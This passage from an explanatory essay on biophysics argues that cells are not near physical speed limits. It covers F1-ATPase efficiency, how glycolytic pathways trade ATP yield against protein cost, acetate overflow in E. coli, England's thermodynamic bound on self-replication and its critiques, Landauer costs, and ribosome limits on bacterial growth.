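A defender of the wider argument could reply that F1 loses almost no energy internally, even at 50 turns a second, so perhaps evolution has already found the best possible combination of efficiency and speed.

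Theory does suggest that a motor can have both. Tu and Cao (2018), in *Design principles and optimal performance for molecular motors under realistic constraints*, modelled the motor that turns a bacterium's tail. Their motor slides down an energy slope, producing torque as it goes, and then waits at the bottom until a chemical step lifts it onto the next slope. The waits limit its top speed, which is

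top speed = stepping rate while waiting × angle per step

A good design allows the chemical step only in a narrow window just before the bottom of the slope. A heavily loaded motor moves slowly through this window, so it usually steps before it reaches the bottom and skips the wait. It can then keep a high torque over a wide range of speeds. Tu and Cao call this gating, and they describe its effect with an approximate formula:

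τ + ω e^(−qτ/ω) = 1

Here τ is torque as a share of its maximum, ω is speed as a share of its unloaded value, and q measures how much faster the motor steps in the window than at the bottom. With q = 0 the curve is a straight line, and maximum power is 25% of the product of maximum torque and unloaded speed. With q = 1 maximum power rises to about 54% of that product, so gating more than doubles the power without using more energy per step.

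F1 seems to do something similar. Toyabe, Ueno and Muneyuki concluded in *Recovery of state-specific potential of molecular motor from single-molecule trajectory* (2011) that F1 is so efficient mainly because its chemical state changes at particular shaft angles.

In *Mechanisms for achieving high speed and efficiency in biomolecular machines* (2019), Jason Wagoner and Ken Dill describe another method, splitting a large work step into smaller ones. If a motor does 10 kT of work per step and has its energy barrier at the very end, the load slows that step by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With two steps of 5 kT, the load slows each by a factor of only e⁵, or about 148. If each small step is as fast without a load as the original one, the motor does the same total work about 75 times faster. F1's 80° and 40° movements are a natural example of such a split, although they don't show how much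 speed F1 gains from it.

In Tu and Cao's model, a stronger pull between the motor and its track gives more power but also causes more backward steps that waste fuel. The best design balances power against wasted fuel, and its maximum efficiency is slightly below 100%.

All this makes F1 an impressive motor, but it weakens the argument that such an efficient motor must be near its maximum speed. If good design lets a motor run faster with little loss of efficiency, then high efficiency doesn't show that the motor can't run faster. Tu and Cao's formula doesn't set a maximum speed either, because q is a ratio of stepping rates and stays the same if every chemical step speeds up by the same factor.

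### A motor with other rate constants

In measurements at stall, F1 turns nearly all of an ATP's free energy into work, so no replacement could get much more work from the same molecule. Cannell's claim about energy efficiency therefore holds up well for work per ATP.

The measured speeds are not general in that way, because they depend on the rate constants of one group of proteins. A speed measured in one direction doesn't even apply to the same motor running in the other. *Asymmetric enzyme kinetics of F1-ATPase* (Nakayama and Toyabe, 2024) found that F1 makes ATP faster than the standard rate law for enzymes predicts when the molecules it needs are scarce, but follows that law when it breaks ATP down. The figure of 130 turns a second comes from breaking ATP down, so it is not a limit on how fast F1 can make ATP.

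Chemistry could still make a much faster F1 hard to build. Noji and Ueno report that the motor binds ATP 235 times more tightly as the shaft turns through 60°. That change provides kT ln 235, or about 5.5 kT, of energy, enough for a torque of 21 pN·nm, about half of F1's total. But a protein that binds a molecule tightly tends to release it slowly, so weakening the binding to gain speed might reduce the torque. Toyabe and Muneyuki tested an F1 with three altered amino acids. This mutant seems to bind ATP more weakly than the normal motor, and it did less work at stall and wasted energy internally.

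This trade-off could limit every protein motor that runs on ATP, but one altered motor isn't enough evidence for that, and F1 motors from different species differ about tenfold in speed. The trade-off wouldn't apply to a machine that uses no ATP, such as the electrostatic motor whose performance the engineer Eric Drexler calculated.

Replacing F1 with a faster version might not help a cell make more ATP. When Toyabe and Muneyuki applied enough torque to F1, it turned more than ten times as fast as the complete enzyme does when protons drive it. So something other than F1's top speed, such as the proton supply or the rate at which protons pass through Fo, probably limits production in the complete enzyme.

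## Metabolism that gives up energy for speed

ATP synthase is one enzyme in a cell's metabolism, the network of reactions that breaks down food and builds new cell material. Several common routes through this network produce much less ATP from a molecule of sugar than they could, partly because every chemical reaction can also run backward.

### Why a frugal reaction needs more enzyme

Suppose an enzyme turns molecule A into molecule B, and sometimes turns B back into A. Let J₊ and J₋ be the number of conversions per second in each direction. Their ratio depends only on ΔG, the change in free energy when A becomes B, which is negative if the reaction runs forward overall:

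J₊/J₋ = e^(−ΔG/RT)

RT is kT for a mole of molecules, about 2.6 kilojoules at body temperature, so this is the same relation that linked a motor's forward and backward steps to its dissipation. If the reaction also makes ATP, ΔG includes only the free energy that isn't stored in the ATP.

Beard and Qian (2007), in *Relationship between Thermodynamic Driving Force and One-Way Fluxes in Reversible Processes*, used a thought experiment to prove that the ratio of reverse to forward flux between A and B, J₋/J₊, equals e^(ΔG/RT). In it, every A that comes from a B is labelled, and it loses the label when it turns back into B. In a steady state, labelled molecules must turn into B as often as B turns into them, so the labelled share of A is J₋/J₊. Labelled A is also in equilibrium with B, because nothing else adds or removes it, so this share also equals e^(ΔG/RT). The proof assumes a dilute solution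 and conservation of mass, but nothing about how the enzyme works.

Only the difference between the two fluxes is net product. If x = −ΔG/RT, the share of all conversions that yield net product is

(J₊ − J₋)/(J₊ + J₋) = (eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1) = tanh(x/2)

| x | Free energy dissipated (kJ per mole) | Share of conversions that yield net product | Enzyme needed, compared with a one-way reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
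| 0.1 | 0.26 | 5% | 20 times |
| 1 | 2.6 | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 13 | 99% | 1.01 times |

The last column assumes that each enzyme makes the same total number of conversions per second in every row. Some papers divide the net product by J₊ alone, which gives 1 − e^(−x), or 10%, 63% and 99% for the three rows.

Cutting the dissipation from 5 kT to 1 kT per molecule saves a fifth of the energy in an ATP and roughly doubles the enzyme needed. Cutting it further to 0.1 kT saves less than another twentieth of an ATP and multiplies the enzyme needed by another factor of nine. *The Protein Cost of Metabolic Fluxes* points out that no amount of enzyme produces a net flux at zero dissipation.

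### Two ways to break down sugar

Bacteria have two common pathways for breaking down glucose without oxygen. In the Embden–Meyerhof–Parnas (EMP) pathway, the cell uses two ATP to prepare the glucose, splits it in half and gets two ATP from each half, a net gain of two. In the Entner–Doudoroff (ED) pathway, it uses one ATP and gets two from only one of the halves, a net gain of one.

Flamholz, Noor and colleagues (2013), in *Glycolytic strategy as a tradeoff between energy yield and protein cost*, asked why so many bacteria use the ED pathway, which has half the ATP yield of the EMP pathway. They first computed the concentrations of intermediate molecules that would make each pathway's least favourable reaction as favourable as possible. At these concentrations, the least favourable EMP reactions dissipated only 2.9 kilojoules per mole, compared with 6.4 for the least favourable ED reactions.

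They then calculated how much protein each pathway needs to process the same amount of glucose per second. If all the enzymes were equally fast, EMP would need about 3.5 times as much protein as ED. With measured enzyme speeds, it would need about five times as much. The difference comes partly from reverse flux and partly from a shortage of raw material. To keep a weak reaction moving forward, the cell has to keep the reaction's product scarce, but the next enzyme uses that product as its raw material and so often has nothing to work on.

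If this explanation is right, bacteria that depend on these pathways for all their ATP should tend to use EMP. Bacteria with oxygen get 25 to 30 ATP from each glucose they burn completely, so one ATP matters less to them. The genomes of more than 500 microbes fit this pattern. Among the species that Flamholz and colleagues could classify, 97% of those that live without oxygen had genes for only the EMP pathway, compared with 55% of those that need oxygen. This is only a tendency, since *E. coli* has both pathways and grows quickly with oxygen but still mostly uses EMP.

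That paper calculated how much enzyme protein the pathways need. In *Thermodynamics shapes the in vivo enzyme burden of glycolytic pathways*, Khana, Jen and colleagues (2025) used mass spectrometry to measure the amounts in three species of bacteria.

| Bacterium | Pathway | ATP (or equivalent) per glucose | Protein per unit of glucose flux, including sugar uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zymomonas mobilis* | ED | 1 | 1 |
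| *Escherichia coli* | EMP | 2 | about 2 |
| *Clostridium thermocellum* | a variant of EMP | 4 | about 5 |

*Z. mobilis* also consumed glucose about five times as fast as *E. coli*.

The researchers also observed some reactions running backward. They fed the cells ethanol, an end product of fermentation, that contained a heavy form of carbon. In *C. thermocellum*, 70% of one of the molecules from which the cell makes ethanol then contained the heavy carbon, while in *Z. mobilis* they detected none. *C. thermocellum* needed about nine times as much protein as *Z. mobilis* to ferment the same amount of glucose.

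Three species are a small sample, and they differ in more than their thermodynamics. *E. coli*'s sugar-uptake system, for example, dissipates a lot of free energy but still needs a lot of protein, perhaps because it also helps regulate the cell. A comparison within one species is therefore useful. When *Z. mobilis* has to get its nitrogen from nitrogen gas, it breaks down glucose about 40% faster, although the amounts of most of the pathway's enzymes hardly change. The free energy dissipated by one reaction rose from 0.90 to 1.62 kilojoules per mole, which the researchers calculated would raise its net flux 1.8-fold. The reactions that were already almost one-way can't have gained much this way, so something else must have sped them up.

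Engineers have made the same trade on purpose. Khana and colleagues cite a project that raised the final ethanol concentration by 38% by replacing part of *C. thermocellum*'s pathway with reactions that dissipate more energy.

It's also doubtful that the common pathways are the best available compromises. *Pathway Thermodynamics Highlights Kinetic Obstacles in Central Metabolism* compares natural pathways by their ATP yield and the driving force of their weakest reaction. It names three less common variants on the Pareto frontier for these two measures, and standard EMP and standard ED are not among them. Cells may have other reasons to avoid those variants, but this is some evidence against calling cells Pareto optimal without specifying the measures.

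### Why fast-growing bacteria throw away acetate

When *E. coli* has oxygen, it can burn sugar completely to carbon dioxide, a process called respiration. But fast-growing *E. coli* releases some of its sugar as acetate, which still contains usable energy. *Modelling overflow metabolism in Escherichia coli with flux balance analysis* cites losses of up to 15% of the glucose. Yeast releases alcohol under similar conditions, and many cancer cells release lactate.

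Basan, Hui and colleagues (2015), in *Overflow metabolism in E. coli results from efficient proteome allocation*, grew *E. coli* on various sugars and measured how much acetate the cells released. The cells released none below a growth rate of 0.76 per hour (one doubling every 55 minutes), and above that rate acetate release rose linearly with growth rate. The type of sugar seemed to matter only through its effect on growth.

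Their explanation is a budget. A cell has a limited amount of protein to divide between making ATP by fermentation, making ATP by respiration, and building new cell material:

φ_f + φ_r + φ_BM = 1

Each φ is a share of the cell's protein. Respiration gets more ATP from each sugar molecule, but fermentation gets more ATP per second from each gram of protein. When sugar is scarce, the cell grows fastest by respiring. When sugar is plentiful, it grows faster if it ferments some of the sugar, because that frees protein for ribosomes and other growth machinery.

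The researchers tested this by forcing cells to make large amounts of a protein they had no use for. If protein is the scarce resource, acetate should then appear at lower growth rates. It did, and the threshold fell in proportion to the useless protein:

threshold = 0.76 × (1 − φ_useless/0.47) per hour

If a fifth of the protein is useless, this gives a growth rate of 0.44 per hour, or one doubling every 95 minutes. Cells that couldn't make the proteins for swimming, which are not needed in a well-stirred flask, had more protein available for other uses and released less acetate. Cells whose membranes leaked protons, which wastes energy, released more acetate.

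Basan and colleagues measured the enzymes directly and found that fermentation produced about 1.9 times as much ATP per unit of protein as respiration. A computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism in *ECMpy, a Simplified Workflow for Constructing Enzymatic Constrained Metabolic Network Model* gives a ratio of nearly four.

### Does protein cost explain it?

Shen, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial ATP generation is more proteome efficient than glycolysis*, concluded the opposite for cells with mitochondria, the compartments where yeast and animal cells respire. If respiration makes more ATP per unit of protein in these cells, saving protein can't be why they ferment. Shen and colleagues found that yeasts that ferment even with oxygen present don't grow especially well in those conditions, but outgrow respiring cells when oxygen runs short. They suggest that these yeasts keep a mix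 of proteins that works in both conditions, and that fermenting with oxygen present is a side effect.

A 2025 paper, *Glycolytic ATP production enables rapid mammalian cell growth*, defends the explanation that fast-growing cells ferment because fermentation needs less protein than respiration to make ATP at the same rate. It estimates that *E. coli* could grow at up to 0.56 per hour and baker's yeast at up to 0.29 if all their ATP-making protein went into respiration. About 27% of the measured ATP production rates for *E. coli* and 43% for yeast were higher than respiration alone could support. The *E. coli* estimate looks too low for at least some conditions, because Basan's bacteria grew at up to 0.76 per hour without releasing acetate.

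Some of the disagreement is about how to calculate ATP output per unit of protein. *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies*, a theoretical paper from 2026, notes that studies differ in which proteins they count. In its model, a less efficient pathway takes over at high growth rates only if it allows a higher maximum growth rate than the more efficient one, and this maximum is directly related to ATP output per unit of protein.

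Which pathway is more protein-efficient may also depend on the nutrients available. In the model from *Overflow metabolism originates from growth optimization and cell heterogeneity* (2025), respiration is more protein-efficient when nutrients are poor, and the best strategy can switch to fermentation as they improve. The model also includes variation between individual cells and, according to the paper, accounts for both Shen's data and Basan's.

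*Control and regulation of acetate overflow in Escherichia coli* describes other proposed causes, including a shortage of space on the membrane, where respiration takes place, and the need to recycle helper molecules. In *Systems biology approach reveals that overflow metabolism of acetate in Escherichia coli*, Valgepea, Adamberg and colleagues (2010) traced the start of the switch to a drop in the activity of an enzyme that processes acetate, at a growth rate of only 0.27 per hour. This drop could be how the cell carries out a strategy that saves protein, so the two explanations are compatible.

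For *E. coli*, the protein budget seems to be the best explanation so far. It correctly predicted the effects of several quite different changes to the cell. Also, the useless protein stays in the cell's interior, so a lack of membrane space wouldn't easily explain why it led to more acetate. The explanation for yeast and mammalian cells is much less settled.

### When waste wins

Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, used simulations and biochemical evidence to explain how natural selection can favour a cell that wastes food it shares with other cells.

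Suppose an efficient cell gets 30 ATP from each sugar molecule and uses one molecule a second, while a fast cell gets 10 ATP from each but uses six a second. The fast cell makes 60 ATP a second and the efficient cell makes 30. If equal numbers of both live in one flask, the fast cells take six-sevenths of the sugar and grow faster. A flask of only efficient cells would get three times as much ATP from the same sugar as a flask of only fast cells, but in a mixed flask the fast cells consume the sugar that the efficient cells leave.

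Pfeiffer and colleagues treat energy-efficient metabolism as a form of cooperation. It can evolve where cells stay in place, because an efficient cell's neighbours are then likely to be its relatives.

Selection can favour yield over rate, even in the species described above. *C. thermocellum* lives on cellulose, which it can break down only slowly, and Khana and colleagues think this is why it evolved a pathway with such a high ATP yield. In *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli’s decision between fermentation and respiration*, a model of *E. coli* gets the most from its carbon when growth is slow and minimises protein cost when growth is fast, shifting gradually between growth rates of about 0.6 and 0.9 per hour.

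### How efficient is a whole cell?

In *Thermodynamic efficiency of microbial growth is low but optimal for maximal growth*, Westerhoff, Hellingwerf and Van Dam (1983) compared the free energy that microbes store in new cell material with the free energy they release by breaking down food. On food that is more oxidised than the cell, and so carries less energy per carbon atom, efficiency approached 24%.

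This number matches a theoretical optimum. J. W. Stucki had studied a machine whose flows are proportional to the forces driving them, and which may leak. Let c measure the leak, from 0 for a perfectly coupled machine to 1 for one whose input does nothing for its output. The machine's highest possible efficiency, and its output when it runs at that efficiency, are

η = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

output ∝ c√(1 − c²)/(1 + c)

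With no leak (c = 0), efficiency is 100% and output is zero, because the machine is stalled. At c = 0.1, efficiency is 82% and output is about 30% of its peak. Output peaks at c = 0.618, where efficiency is 24%. This efficiency differs from the 50% figure for a motor at maximum power because Stucki varied the leak while keeping the machine at its most efficient load.

The match suggests that selection tuned microbes for fast growth, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A microbe often uses the same food as both fuel and building material, so researchers have to decide how much to count as each. Westerhoff (1993), in *Nonequilibrium thermodynamic considerations of the efficiency, control, and regulation of microbial growth*, showed that the calculated efficiency depends heavily on this choice. It approaches 22% if all the carbon dioxide counts as burnt fuel, but the same data give 54%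 under the requirement that building cell material neither uses nor releases oxygen. The 54% figure happens to match another of Stucki's optima, one that gives efficiency more weight.

The efficiency is negative on energy-rich food, as low as −90% under the first definition. Turning such food into cell material already releases free energy, so growth doesn't need the energy from burning fuel. *Can microbial growth yield be estimated using simple thermodynamic analogies* argues that the whole concept of efficiency used here is internally inconsistent.

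Stucki's assumption that flows are proportional to driving forces also conflicts with some data. *Microbial Pathway Thermodynamics* found that when cells switched from respiration to fermentation, they grew faster even though the driving force from breaking down food got smaller. A proportional model can't produce that result, although it may work when cells keep to one way of breaking down food.

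None of these problems makes a growing cell look close to 100% efficient. Westerhoff's paper also explains how a cell can be inefficient while containing excellent parts. The overall efficiency is a product:

efficiency of making ATP × efficiency of using it to build cell material × share of ATP that goes into building

If the first two steps were each 54% efficient and no ATP went elsewhere, the total efficiency would be 29%. The F1 rotary motor is nearly perfectly efficient, but it can't make up for losses in the other steps, so its efficiency is poor evidence of how efficient the whole cell is.

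### Why cells could still be far from a speed limit

A defender of the wider argument might say that cells have been trading energy for speed for billions of years and must have run out of speed to buy. But the trade-offs in this section hold the enzymes' own speeds fixed. In the formula that Flamholz and colleagues use,

enzyme needed = (flux/k_cat) × reverse-flux penalty × scarcity penalty

Here k_cat is the maximum number of conversions per second at one active site, and the scarcity penalty accounts for enzymes that lack raw material. If every k_cat doubled and nothing else changed, the same amount of protein would process twice as much sugar per second, with the same ATP yield. Flamholz and colleagues put k_cat for one EMP enzyme at about 10,000 per second, which they consider much better than average. Chemistry may prevent some other enzymes from reaching that speed, but the flux–force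 relation doesn't, since it fixes only the ratio of forward to backward flux.

In Basan's experiments, ordinary *E. coli* grew on glycerol at less than 0.76 per hour. Three strains that differed only in having mutant versions of the enzyme that starts glycerol breakdown grew faster. Evolution had therefore not brought the ordinary strain to its maximum growth rate on glycerol. The ordinary enzyme may well have advantages in the wild, but then the slower growth is not due to a physical limit.

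The release of acetate is also relevant to the premise that energy per operation is the binding constraint. A cell that releases acetate, a usable fuel, is not short of fuel. It may still be short of ATP, because making ATP takes protein. Using less ATP per operation would free some of that protein for growth, but faster enzymes would relieve the same shortage without reducing the energy per operation.

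## A bacterium copying itself

In a rich broth at body temperature, an *E. coli* cell can copy everything it contains and divide in about 20 minutes. If physics set a minimum for the heat released by this whole process, and cells came close to it, the argument that cells run at their limits would no longer depend on evidence from single parts such as F1.

Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT, calculated such a minimum, which later came up in the forum debate over Cannell's claims. In his 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, he concluded that *E. coli* produces less than three times the heat that physics requires. In the 2013 journal version, which has the same title, he changed this to less than six times.

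### The least heat a copy can produce

The more free energy a single molecular step dissipates, the rarer its reverse. England extended this rule to an entire process. Let state I be a flask of broth with one bacterium in it, and state II the same flask one division time later, with two. Then

heat/kT + change in entropy ≥ ln(p_forward/p_back)

Here p_forward is the probability that a flask in state I reaches state II in one division time, and p_back is the probability that a flask in state II returns to state I in the same time. Entropy measures how many arrangements are available to the molecules in the flask, on a logarithmic scale. The inequality assumes that the temperature is constant and that the molecules jostle at random without building up momentum, but it assumes nothing about how a bacterium grows.

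Since p_forward is close to 1, the minimum heat depends almost entirely on p_back. Nobody has seen a bacterium turn back into food, so England looked for a more likely event whose probability he could estimate. He argued that a cell is less likely to revert to food than to have all its **peptide bonds**, the links between neighbouring amino acids in its proteins, break in water by chance.

The other cell would normally divide in 20 minutes. For it to remain unchanged, its enzymes would have to reject every molecule that reached them, which is far less likely than a cell falling apart. England therefore assumed that it divides slightly early and that one of its daughters also falls apart. The most likely way back to state I then involves two disintegrations, which is why his formulas contain a factor of 2.

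| Input for *E. coli* | Value |
|---|---|
| Peptide bonds in a new cell | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Dry mass | 0.3 picograms |
| Division time | 20 minutes |
| Lifetime of a peptide bond in water | about 600 years |
| Measured heat per division | 220 kT per peptide bond |
| Entropy cost of turning broth into a cell | at most 10 kT per peptide bond |

The last figure is a deliberately generous guess. Confining an amino acid from the broth inside a folded protein takes about 12 kT, but the cell also converts roughly one oxygen molecule into carbon dioxide for each amino acid, which offsets about 6 kT of that.

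### Why three times became six

Write n for the number of peptide bonds, L for the lifetime of a bond and T for the division time. Leaving out the entropy cost, the preprint's minimum is

heat per bond ≥ 2 ln(nL/T) kT

This comes to about 75 kT, a little over a third of the measured 220 kT. More than half of it, about 42 kT, comes from having n inside the logarithm, which is hard to justify. If each bond breaks independently with probability T/L, the probability that all n break is (T/L)ⁿ. The logarithm of this is n ln(T/L), where n appears only outside the logarithm. The preprint's formula in effect describes bonds breaking one after another.

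The journal version treats the bonds as independent but adds a complication, which is that the cell keeps making new bonds until it starts to fall apart. If it falls apart over a time t, about n(1 + t/T) bonds have to break, each with probability t/L. So

ln p = n(1 + t/T) ln(t/L)

With a short t, the bonds have little time to break. With a long t, there are more of them to break. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most likely t:

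T/t + 1 = ln(L/t)

For a 20-minute division and a 600-year lifetime, t is about 65 seconds, which England rounds to one minute. He drops the small correction for new bonds, so ln p is −n(T/t + 1), or −21n. Two disintegrations double this, making the minimum 42 kT per bond. Without the rounding it would be 39 kT. The measured heat is 5.2 times 42 kT, hence "less than six times". Adding the full 10 kT for entropy to the minimum lowers the ratio to about 4.

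The twofold change between versions came from a correction to the probability estimate, while the bacterium and its measured heat stayed the same. Because the number changes this much with the model, it is only a rough guide to how much energy a better design could save.

### How weakly the minimum depends on time

A cell could divide much faster without raising the minimum by much, because division time appears inside a logarithm. The following figures are calculated from England's two formulas, but he did not publish them. They leave out the entropy cost and the rounding.

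| Division time | Minimum heat per bond, preprint | Minimum heat per bond, journal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 75 kT | 39 kT |
| 2 minutes | 80 kT | 44 kT |
| 1.2 seconds | 89 kT | 53 kT |
| 1.2 milliseconds | 103 kT | 68 kT |

In the preprint's formula, each tenfold increase in speed adds 2 ln 10 kT, or about 4.6 kT, to the heat that must be released per bond. *E. coli* releases 220 kT per bond, so even a cell that divided in a millisecond could meet the requirement without releasing more heat per copy than *E. coli* does now.

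With the full entropy contribution included, the preprint's minimum reaches 220 kT only when division is about 10²⁹ times faster, taking around 10⁻²⁶ seconds. Light travels less than a hundredth of the width of a proton in that time. The journal formula allows division about 10³⁶ times faster. A limit this loose is no use for estimating how fast a bacterium, or anything else made of atoms, could copy itself.

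England writes in the journal version that, as far as his result goes, *E. coli* might grow "dramatically faster" while giving off the same heat, and that the cell's slowest reactions probably set much tighter limits. MIT News covered the paper under a headline about how quickly a bacterium can grow, although the finding was that *E. coli* gives off at most about six times more heat than it needs to.

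### Fragile molecules and fast ones

England also gives a general version for any replicator:

total entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the materials it came from. His simplest example is an RNA molecule that doubles every hour by joining two pieces of RNA. RNA breaks down in water with a half-life of about four years, so the minimum is ln(4 years/1 hour), or roughly 10 kT. The joining reaction releases about 16 kT. DNA would last about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to about 26 kT, so the same reaction couldn't drive a DNA replicator at that speed.

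On this account, a replicator that breaks down faster can also grow faster, because the heat limits only the ratio of g to δ. If both rates were a thousand times higher, the population would grow a thousand times faster for the same minimum heat.

The DNA result looks odd because the enzyme that copies DNA in bacteria adds about 1,000 letters a second. England answers that an enzyme attached to the DNA should also make the reverse reaction much faster, so the ratio of the two rates need not break the limit. In the simple motors, a lower energy barrier likewise raised the rate constants for steps in both directions.

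The estimated minimum for *E. coli* may be too high. It assumes that a peptide bond lasts 600 years, which is its lifetime in water with no enzyme nearby, but cells contain enzymes that cut proteins far more quickly. Each tenfold cut in the assumed lifetime lowers the minimum by nearly 5 kT per bond. England thinks the true minimum may instead be higher than his estimate, because he ignored how unlikely it is for carbon dioxide to turn back into oxygen. Nobody knows which correction is larger.

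### Does the limit apply to growth and decay at all?

In *Biology and Nonequilibrium*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015) replaced the random forces in England's derivation with ordinary deterministic motion and obtained essentially the same inequality, along with a variant that also holds in quantum mechanics. He defended the crude estimates of p_back, arguing that only their logarithm matters. He left England's biological conclusions as they were, but wrote that they deserved "further scrutiny".

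On the standard reading of the general formula, which *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) repeats, a replicator's growth rate depends on the heat it releases, its internal entropy and its durability. Artemy Kolchinsky, who works on the thermodynamics of living systems, argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) that no such relationship can exist.

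His argument is easiest to follow with a molecule X that copies itself from a raw material A. There are two routes between A and X:

- **Copying:** X + A → 2X, whose reverse is "uncopying", in which one X helps another turn back into A.
- **Spontaneous change:** A → X without help, whose reverse is X falling apart into A.

Copying and spontaneous formation both turn one A into one X, so they release the same free energy and must have the same ratio of forward to backward rates. Suppose that ratio is 1,000, and copying makes 1,000 new molecules a second while uncopying destroys one. England's formula applies only if each X decays at a fixed rate of its own, so spontaneous decay has to outpace uncopying. If spontaneous decay destroys ten molecules a second, spontaneous formation must produce 10,000, ten times as many as copying does. Most X molecules then appear without any copying, so X isn't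 really a replicator.

If uncopying is the main reverse process instead, the decay rate per molecule rises with the concentration of X, because uncopying needs two X molecules to meet. Either way, g and δ can't both be the constant rates in the growth equation. Kolchinsky also shows that if they were, the minimum dissipation per copy would increase without limit as the population grew.

Real replicators die at steady rates, but they decay into waste rather than their original ingredients. England knowingly used the rate of breakdown into waste as a stand-in for the rate of true reversal, which he assumed would be slower. Kolchinsky objects that true reversal isn't always slower. The RNA in England's example takes years to fall apart in water, but with enough pyrophosphate, a by-product of the joining reaction, that reaction can run in reverse in as little as a minute per letter.

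Even where the assumption holds, the limit can be too weak to be useful. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. If that is the decay rate, copying a whole bacterium must dissipate at least 7.6 kT, less than half the energy of one ATP. The actual figure is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ kT. Kolchinsky argues that copying and dying are separate processes, so no general law connects their rates. He credits Saakian and Qian with an earlier version of this point.

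Kolchinsky accepts the inequality between states I and II, so there is still a minimum heat for turning broth into a bacterium. But he questions whether anyone can estimate it by imagining peptide bonds breaking. The probability in the journal version is about e^(−6.7 × 10¹⁰), and he doubts that we can use common sense to judge whether a cell running its chemistry backward is more or less likely than that. His objection seems to rule out any precise use of "six times", though the true ratio could still be small.

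### What it costs to write a letter

Another version of the claim starts from information. When a ribosome adds an amino acid to a protein, it selects one of 20 kinds, and when a cell copies DNA, it selects one of four letters at each position. Selecting a specific sequence from a random mixture requires the same minimum energy per bit as erasing information, the Landauer limit of about 0.7 kT.

One objection is that cells can't get near this limit because their unit of energy, ATP, is far too large. One ATP supplies 20 kT, which at the limit would be enough for nearly 30 bits. *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* raises this objection and replies that cells are still vastly more energy-efficient than computers. That may be true, but it doesn't show that cells get near the limit.

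How far the cell is from the limit depends on how many bits it copies per ATP. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) calculated this for both kinds of copying in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*.

| | Making protein | Copying DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per letter | 20 | 4 |
| Information per letter | 4.3 bits | 2 bits |
| Minimum energy per letter | 3.0 kT | 1.4 kT |
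| ATP spent per letter | 4 | 12 |
| Energy spent, compared with the minimum | 26 times | 165 times |

A ribosome uses about one ATP per bit, so its ratio of 26 is close to the number of bits that one ATP could supply energy for at the limit. DNA copying, Cannell's example of a process near the limit, uses about six ATP per bit.

These ratios depend on what the minimum includes. Here it covers only the choice of letters, not the energy needed to collect loose molecules into a chain. Treating every molecule as distinguishable from every other accounts for part of that energy and lowers both ratios to about 16. *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways* puts molecular biological systems at 20 to 10,000 times the ideal minimum. *Life's Energy and Information* reports the view that living systems are "fairly close to the Landauer limit", but warns that such estimates depend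 on what counts as processing one bit.

Kempes and colleagues call the ribosome's efficiency astonishing, but they don't conclude that evolution has reached a limit. They point out that most chemical processes that could do the same job might be about as efficient, and that evolution could conceivably have found a better one.

At least one part of a cell does get close to the Landauer limit. *E. coli* has a valve in its membrane that opens under tension to stop the cell from bursting. Çetiner, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel*, treated the valve as a one-bit memory and found that the heat it released approached the limit when they switched it slowly. This is expected, because only a reversible process reaches the limit, and a reversible process takes infinitely long.

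The limit has no term for time. Kempes and colleagues estimate that yeast, mammalian cells and large bacteria all spend about the same energy per amino acid, close to the amount used at the ribosome. But yeast adds about ten times as many amino acids per gram per second as an average-sized bacterium. Energy per operation is therefore a poor predictor of throughput, even among living cells.

The energy needed to copy a genome is also a tiny part of the energy a cell uses. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the minimum power needed. For a typical genome of 5 million letters and a division time of 1,000 seconds, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, while a typical bacterium uses about 10⁻¹² watts. Solé and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, note that reaction speeds may constrain life more tightly than thermodynamics does.

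### What limits division time

At its fastest, *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, roughly half the time it needs to copy its genome. It can do this because it starts each round of copying before the last one ends, so each daughter inherits a partly copied genome. The genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, and two copying machines start at one point and work in opposite directions. At 1,000 pairs a second each, they need nearly 40 minutes.

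Ribosomes are harder to get around because they have to make their own protein. Adding more of them doesn't help, since each new ribosome is one more that the cell must copy before it divides. In the model that Kempes and colleagues use, the number of ribosomes a cell needs becomes infinite at a certain growth rate, which is

maximum growth rate = (ribosome speed / ribosome length) − ribosome breakdown rate

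The proteins in an *E. coli* ribosome contain roughly 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome can link at most about 20 amino acids a second. At that speed, it needs about 375 seconds, or just over six minutes, to make the protein for another ribosome. Because new ribosomes also make protein, a population of ribosomes that made only more ribosomes and never broke down would double every 4.3 minutes.

A cell made only of ribosomes would starve, so real cells are slower. For *E. coli* to divide every 20 minutes, about 22% of the protein it makes must be ribosomal. The fastest-growing bacterium known, *Vibrio natriegens*, can double in just under 10 minutes. If its ribosomes are like *E. coli*'s, that share rises to more than 43%, leaving much less for the enzymes that supply energy and raw materials. The same trade-off explains why fast-growing *E. coli* releases acetate.

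At the other extreme, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis takes most of a day to divide. Its ribosomes work by the same basic chemistry, and something other than the ribosome limit keeps it from dividing faster.

If ribosomes worked twice as fast, the 4.3-minute minimum would fall to about 2.2 minutes, and each amino acid would still take four ATP. Speeding them up may be difficult, because a ribosome has to wait for the right amino acid to arrive and reject the wrong ones, and a faster one would probably make more mistakes. This is a good reason to expect any protein-based cell to take minutes to divide, but the limit comes from the ribosome's speed and size, not from a minimum energy per operation.

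### Four kilowatts per kilogram

England's inputs also give the power density of a growing cell. The heat of one division is

220 × 1.6 × 10⁹ × 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules

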